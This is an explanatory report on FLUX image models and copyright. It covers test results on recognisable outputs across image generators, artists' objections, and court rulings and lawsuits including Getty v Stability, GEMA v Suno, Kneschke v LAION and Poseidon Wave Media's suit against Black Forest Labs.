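|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0% | 34% |
| PixArt-Sigma | 0% | 35% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0% | 44% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% |
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% |
| Average of all 14 | 12% | 34% |

FLUX.1 [dev] therefore produced recognisable material exactly as often as the average model. It did so most often for superheroes, with 59% of the 60-word descriptions leading to a recognisable result, although none named the character. The rate for celebrities was only 4%. Hoag and colleagues suggest that low celebrity rates could come from vague descriptions or from developers removing celebrities from the training data, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

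All three models with no refusals have open weights, and the researchers ran them on their own machines. A company that offers a model only through its own service can block prompts or check pictures before delivering them, but someone who downloads FLUX.1 [dev] can run it without such a filter. The 0% refusal rate applies to models run this way. The team did not test BFL's paid service, and the refusal rate isn't evidence about the training data.

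Amazon's Titan refused half of the prompts, but about a third of those it accepted still led to recognisable material, much the same proportion as for FLUX. Titan may therefore be as able as FLUX to reproduce these characters, with its filter hiding much of that ability. Hoag and colleagues say they did not set out to assess anyone's training practices.

The percentages are rough. On a separate set of 14,809 images, the AI judge was right only 67.7% of the time, and it tended to flag protected material where there was none. The comparison between models is more reliable than the individual figures, because the same judge assessed all the models.

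### What artists object to

The objection aimed most directly at FLUX came in June 2026, after the film director Martin Scorsese became an adviser to BFL and appeared in a company video storyboarding a scene with FLUX. The film-maker Boots Riley was among those upset by it, according to Dark Horizons' *Art Directors Are Not Happy With Scorsese*. The Art Directors Guild accused Scorsese of turning his back on the people who had helped him make his films. *Martin Scorsese pod ostrzałem po słowach o AI* (Piwoński, 2026) describes the guild as a union of nearly three thousand storyboard artists, illustrators, set designers and other film workers.

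The guild also objected to the training data. In the statement published in TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support*, it wrote that such systems depend on copyrighted work "likely scraped from the internet without consent, credit, compensation or transparency". This was the same inference Ars Technica made, and the guild offered no new evidence about FLUX. Its complaint about transparency doesn't depend on that inference, because BFL had not named its suppliers and the guild's members couldn't find out whether their work was in the data.

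Other objections concern image generators or AI companies in general. In an essay for Stanford's JSK Journalism Fellowships, a journalist on leave from the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* describes an audience gasping at an AI output shown next to the original picture. Some news organisations have licensed their archives to AI companies, and the journalist fears that they charged too little.

People who appear in photographs have reason to object even if they don't own the copyright. Yarkoni and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4, given the prompt "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt", could produce a person whom they traced to a picture on the shopping site Redbubble. Clothing models earn money by posing for such pictures. This finding is about Stable Diffusion, not FLUX.

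Imitation is a separate complaint. The guild rejected the idea that generative AI could mimic or outshine its members' work. An illustrator can lose commissions to a model that copies their style without reproducing any one picture, so searching for near copies won't settle this complaint. Copyright generally protects particular works rather than a style.

Artists can't easily check whether FLUX was trained on their work. Photographers could search LAION's public index for their pictures, but for FLUX the alternative is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a model trained on a given image. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that many published successes come from models that researchers had given extra training on a small set of images, which such models memorize strongly. The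 same tests work much less well on the huge collections used for a model's main training. Qi's team got better results by rewording an image's caption and checking whether the model kept producing similar pictures, but this still gives only a probability that the developer used the image.

### How BFL and its supporters reply

Black Forest Labs does not appear to have answered the guild directly. It presents its partnership with Scorsese as a way for a director to show colleagues what he has in mind, with human taste and judgement "at the center". In that presentation, Scorsese says he has drawn his own storyboards for 70 years. This addresses the fear that FLUX will replace artists, but not the question of whose work it was trained on. According to Piwoński, Scorsese later tried to calm the dispute but had made little progress by early July.

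The California disclosure is the closest BFL has come to answering critics about its training data. Even if BFL paid for all the data it acquired privately, the money may have gone to a broker rather than to the artists.

From the New World reports that Anjney Midha, a BFL board member and an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, defended FLUX by contrasting its pictures with those of Google's Gemini, which critics had accused of political bias. His comparison was about what users should be free to make. The same article warned that xAI might be liable for copyright infringement.

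A better argument for open models is that open weights make it easier for outsiders to look for copies. Yarkoni's team could download FLUX.1 [schnell] and test it in the same way as Stable Diffusion, but Midjourney had no public programming interface, so they had to use a limited set of prompts through the chat service Discord.

*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) challenges the idea that image generators merely replay their training data. It found consistent statistical differences between whole collections of AI-generated and human art, even though people in an earlier study could tell the two apart only about 58% of the time. This is evidence against wholesale copying by image generators in general, but Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that it doesn't rule out occasional copies. It also doesn't address whether artists agreed to have their work used for training.

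### The contrast with Adobe

Adobe has addressed permission more directly, saying it trains its Firefly image models only on content it has the rights to use. BFL names Adobe among the platforms that build on FLUX, so Adobe can offer customers both Firefly and FLUX models, but its assurance about Firefly's training data doesn't cover FLUX.

Outsiders can't fully verify Adobe's claim either, and having the rights to a picture doesn't resolve every objection. A company may get those rights through a stock library's general terms rather than by asking each artist about AI training. A licensed photograph may also show someone else's character, as the CommonCanvas example suggests. But Adobe has made a specific promise about permission that customers and artists can challenge if it proves false, and BFL has made no comparable promise about FLUX.

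## What have courts decided about models like FLUX, and what is Black Forest Labs accused of?

No court appears to have ruled on whether BFL trained FLUX lawfully. A London court has ruled on Stable Diffusion and a Munich court on a music generator, and Germany's highest civil court is considering how LAION built its dataset. In October 2026, a music company sued BFL in New York.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

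Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* lists the claims Getty served on 12 May 2023: primary and secondary copyright infringement, infringement of database right, trade mark infringement and passing off. Primary infringement means copying a work directly, while secondary infringement means dealing in infringing copies, for example by importing them.

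The court never ruled on the claim about training because Getty dropped it, and this also ended the database claim. UK copyright covers acts in the UK, and Getty accepted that it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Getty also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts involved, SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports.

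Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on the remaining claims on 4 November 2025. Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because early versions of Stable Diffusion had generated pictures with the watermark of iStock, a Getty brand (New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* describes the finding). CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that this success covers only versions 1.x and 2.x. BFL's founders had trained the first of those versions partly without a watermark filter. A similar claim against BFL would require pictures generated by FLUX that carry someone's trade mark.

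The main dispute was about secondary infringement. Getty argued that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the UK by making the model available there. Under UK law, an imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty said the model met this test because training it in the UK would have involved copying photographs, whether or not any were still inside the model.

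The judge agreed that an "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights could in principle qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and she called Getty's central submission "entirely misconceived". She accepted that exposure to Getty's works changes the weights during training, but found that afterwards "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

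Her reasoning depends partly on a finding of fact. Researchers have extracted near copies of a small number of training images from Stable Diffusion, and a claimant who could show that a model had retained a particular photograph would have a better argument than Getty's general one. Because the output claim was no longer before the court, the judge did not have to decide whether any particular picture the model produced was an infringing copy.

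In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement but refused Stability permission to appeal the trade mark finding, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* that the judge said the point could have "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

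BFL is not a party to the High Court case *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), where the defendant is Stability AI Limited. But people in the UK can download FLUX's open weights, just as they could download Stable Diffusion's. If Getty wins its appeal, a rightsholder could argue that FLUX's weights are infringing copies even if BFL did all its training abroad and the model retains no pictures. If Getty loses, that argument will be ruled out for models that store no pictures.

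Neither result would settle whether training on unlicensed photographs is lawful. The judge had her order clarified to say that Getty had withdrawn its primary copyright case and that the court had not ruled on it. Getty is suing Stability separately in the United States, where Getty Images' *Complaint* (2025) opened a case in the Northern District of California on 14 August 2025.

### GEMA v. Suno

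Nine months after the Getty judgment, a Munich court treated a model's weights very differently. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued Suno, an American company whose AI model generates songs. The case concerned five songs and the chorus of a sixth, among them "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool".

According to the judgment of 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026), Suno trained its model in the United States on millions of complete recordings, including the songs in the case. It extracted the songs from YouTube by stream-ripping, which means saving a permanent copy of something a website only offers for streaming. To do this, it bypassed a YouTube protection called the rolling cipher. Part of Suno's system is a diffusion model, like Stable Diffusion.

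GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered one song's prompt 176 times and another's only four times. GEMA said it then chose the outputs that showed the infringement most plainly. This selection makes the outputs weaker evidence of how often Suno copies, but a single recognisable melody can still show that the model is able to reproduce it.

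According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court concluded that Suno's model had memorised the songs, and that a memorised work is a reproduction not covered by the text and data mining exception. It prohibited Suno from storing the songs in Germany "in the form of parameters or other data structures" (translated from the order) and from offering the model there with the songs in it. Suno must also account for its revenue and pay damages. CMS notes that the ruling is not yet final.

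The judges also applied US law to the training in America and decided that it was not fair use, as SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) explains. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls this the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to copyright liability in Germany. An American court would not have to follow the German court's view of fair use.

The London and Munich judgments conflict less than they seem to. In Munich, nobody disputed that the songs were in the training data, and the judges could compare them with recordings from the model. In London, Getty argued that the whole model was an infringing copy, regardless of what it retained. A model can memorise a few famous works and keep no copy of most others. The legal tests also differ. German law defines reproduction as making copies "by any means", whether temporary or permanent, while Getty had to show that the UK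 rules on imported articles covered the model.

The same Munich court had ruled for GEMA against OpenAI in November 2025, in a case about song lyrics that is now under appeal. The editors' headnotes to the ruling in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, include two points that could matter for FLUX. The mining exception covers copies a developer makes to assemble training data, but not the copying that happens when the model is trained. The provider is also responsible for infringing outputs unless the user provoked them, and a simple prompt does not count as provoking them.

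### Why German law matters to BFL

BFL began in Freiburg, and a rightsholder can generally sue a company where it is based. GEMA had to persuade a German court to hear a claim against an American business, but BFL's Freiburg company could hardly object that it is based abroad. However, the official provider of FLUX 3 is the American company Black Forest Labs Inc., so a claimant would still have to work out which company did what.

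If BFL copied pictures in Germany to train FLUX, German copyright law applies to those copies directly. If it trained elsewhere, German law could still apply under the reasoning of the Suno ruling. Suno stored its model on servers in Germany to give German users faster responses, and the court prohibited that storage. Anyone in Germany who downloads FLUX's open weights also stores the model there. If higher courts uphold the Munich approach, each downloaded file could contain an unlawful copy of any protected picture that FLUX has memorised.

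A claimant would first have to prove that the model had memorised their work. GEMA was able to do so with some of the best-known pop songs of the past fifty years, which may well have appeared many times in the training data. Published tests of FLUX.1 [schnell] have found repeated product templates but have not counted copies of individual pictures. The ruling on stored parameters would be little help to an illustrator whose work FLUX was trained on but never reproduces. That illustrator would have to challenge the copying during training instead.

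### Kneschke v. LAION

The German photographer Robert Kneschke is suing LAION over one photograph. A stock photo agency had posted a preview of it online, and LAION downloaded the preview in the second half of 2021 to check whether the picture matched its description. The agency's website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reprints the court's press release in English, gives the history of the case.

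Hamburg's regional court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. The city's higher regional court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, announced on 10 December 2025 that it had rejected Kneschke's appeal (*KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). The appeal judges accepted that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but found that two exceptions justified the copying.

The general mining exception applied because comparing a picture with its caption is an automated analysis that yields information about whether the two match. The agency's ban didn't count as an opt-out, since Kneschke hadn't shown that software in late 2021 could read a reservation written in ordinary language. The research exception also applied because LAION pursues non-commercial purposes, and in the judges' view it did not lose that protection because companies can also use the dataset.

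Kneschke took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, a report from the news agency AFP, describes the hearing. Kneschke's lawyer said that LAION hadn't mined data, because mining means evaluating large quantities and LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and stressed that the case was only about the dataset, not any later training.

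Koch also said that the court would have to refer open questions of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Six days later, Preiss wrote in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) that the German judges were poised to do so. The decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). It may be a referral, in which case a final answer could take years.

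A win for LAION would help people who build datasets far more than companies that train commercial models on them. The Hamburg judges said their decision did not depend on whether training also counts as mining. BFL is a business, so it would probably have to rely on the general exception and respect opt-outs. The finding about the agency's notice may not help BFL either, because that finding depends on what software could read in 2021. BFL says it began collecting data in about 2024, when language models could interpret a plain-language ban much more easily.

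A loss for LAION would not automatically make BFL liable. Kneschke is asking the court to bar LAION from copying his photograph, and nobody has shown that BFL used LAION's data for FLUX.

### Related cases in the United States and at the EU's top court

US courts are also dealing with claims about Stable Diffusion. The artist Sarah Andersen and others filed one on 13 January 2023, and Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) lists it among the pending AI cases. In July 2026 the car photography company Evox Productions also sued, alleging that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt had trained on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

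Advocate General Szpunar of the Court of Justice of the European Union advised in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google that answers from the Gemini chatbot can infringe press publishers' rights, but that AI training mostly remains permitted. dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026) reported this on 4 November.

### What Poseidon Wave Media alleges

Poseidon Wave Media, the company behind the instrumental duo The American Dollar, sued Black Forest Labs Inc. in the federal court in Brooklyn on 20 October 2026. In its complaint, as summarised by PayAuthors, Poseidon says it owns 236 sound recordings and compositions, covered by 164 copyright registrations. No court has yet tested its claims.

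Poseidon alleges that BFL ripped the music from streaming services such as Spotify or YouTube without a licence and used it to train FLUX. Poseidon acknowledges that it can't yet name the exact sources. Its evidence includes the results of 34 prompts that it paid to run on FLUX 3. Each prompt was for a video with a song that sounds like a named American Dollar track, and Poseidon says each result closely resembled that track.

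The company had sued Suno in May over what appears to be the same catalogue. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media* gives identical figures for that case, 236 recordings and compositions and 164 registrations. The figure of 236 therefore seems to be the number of works Poseidon owns, not the number of tracks it has found in FLUX. The prompts cover at most 34 of them.

Besides copyright infringement, Poseidon accuses BFL of violating section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing technical protections on copyrighted works. This claim concerns how BFL got the files, so it could survive even if a court found the training to be fair use. But Poseidon would have to show that BFL bypassed a particular protection, which is difficult when Poseidon doesn't know the source of the files. Poseidon also makes trade-secret claims under state and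 federal law.

Poseidon wants an injunction and statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, the maximum under US law, which applies only to wilful infringement. For 236 works, that would come to $35.4 million, though a court could count fewer works, for example by treating the tracks on one album as a single work. As of 21 October, BFL had not responded to the suit.

### How the complaint compares with the FLUX 3 summary

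BFL published its EU summary of FLUX 3's training data eleven weeks before Poseidon sued. The summary and Poseidon's lawsuit differ on most of the points that both cover.

| | Poseidon's allegation | BFL's public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who collected the material | BFL, by stream-ripping | No crawling by BFL or on its behalf |
| Where the audio came from | Services such as Spotify or YouTube | Licensed datasets only |
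| What it contains | The American Dollar's music | Sound effects, background noise and speech |
| Permission | None | "Data access agreements" |

If BFL ran software that ripped songs from streaming sites, its answer of "No" on crawling would be very hard to defend. But Poseidon's music could have reached FLUX 3 even if all of BFL's answers are true. The summary counts soundtracks as video, and some of BFL's video came from private datasets that rightsholders had not licensed. Instrumental post-rock is the kind of music people put behind travel films and time-lapse footage. If BFL bought such videos from a data broker, it could have trained FLUX 3 on the music and still truthfully reported only licensed datasets for audio.

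In that case, the accusation that BFL itself ripped the songs would be wrong, but the copyright claim could still succeed. BFL would still have copied the soundtracks when it trained the model, and it would need either a fair use defence or a licence that covered the music. A film-maker's licence to put a song in a video doesn't normally allow others to train AI on the song.

### What prompts that name a track can prove

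The 34 prompts are stronger evidence of training on a particular work than a picture of Mickey Mouse is, because few people record covers of a little-known instrumental duo's music. If FLUX 3 reproduces a track's melody when given its title, it most likely learned from that recording paired with some text that identified it.

The strength of this evidence depends largely on how close the results are. When a prompt asks for a song that sounds like a named track, a model that connects the band's name with slow, layered guitar and piano could produce something similar without having processed the track. It might have learned the style from written descriptions or from similar bands. "Closely resembled" is Poseidon's own description, and a resemblance in mood or instruments is much weaker evidence than the same sequence of notes.

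Poseidon could test this by running the same prompts with invented titles, or with a description of the style and no name. If those results came just as close to the real tracks, the titles would have made no difference. It could also ask for music that the band released after BFL finished training. A musicologist who didn't know which prompt produced which result could compare the results. GEMA had an easier task in Munich, because Suno did not dispute that the songs were in its training data.

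Even a convincing match wouldn't show how BFL obtained the music, because nobody could tell from the output whether the track was ripped from Spotify or came from the background of a purchased video. A match would also have a different legal effect for each of the two rights that Poseidon claims. US copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds themselves and doesn't prevent a new recording that imitates them, while copyright in a composition protects the melody. A soundalike could therefore infringe the composition without infringing the recording, though it could still be evidence that BFL had copied the recording for training.

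### What court-ordered disclosure could reveal

If the case survives an early motion to dismiss, it will reach discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side has to give the other relevant documents. Poseidon could then ask for the names of BFL's audio and video suppliers, BFL's contracts with them, and any download logs. Poseidon's experts could search the training files for the 236 recordings with audio fingerprinting, which identifies a recording from its sound even if someone has renamed the file or added speech over it. BFL's engineers might have to testify about who chose the data.

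A search like that would provide much better evidence than any number of prompts. It could show that a track was in the data even if FLUX 3 never reproduces it, and the records stored with the file might show where the file came from. If BFL no longer has the files, Poseidon could demand records from the suppliers, although suppliers outside the United States would be harder to reach.

The public might learn little of this. Courts often let companies keep commercially sensitive documents confidential, and BFL already keeps its suppliers' names confidential. The parties could also settle first. Discovery would centre on Poseidon's music, and so probably on FLUX 3, and BFL could resist requests about the pictures it used for FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 as irrelevant. A photographer or illustrator who wanted those records would probably have to bring a separate claim.
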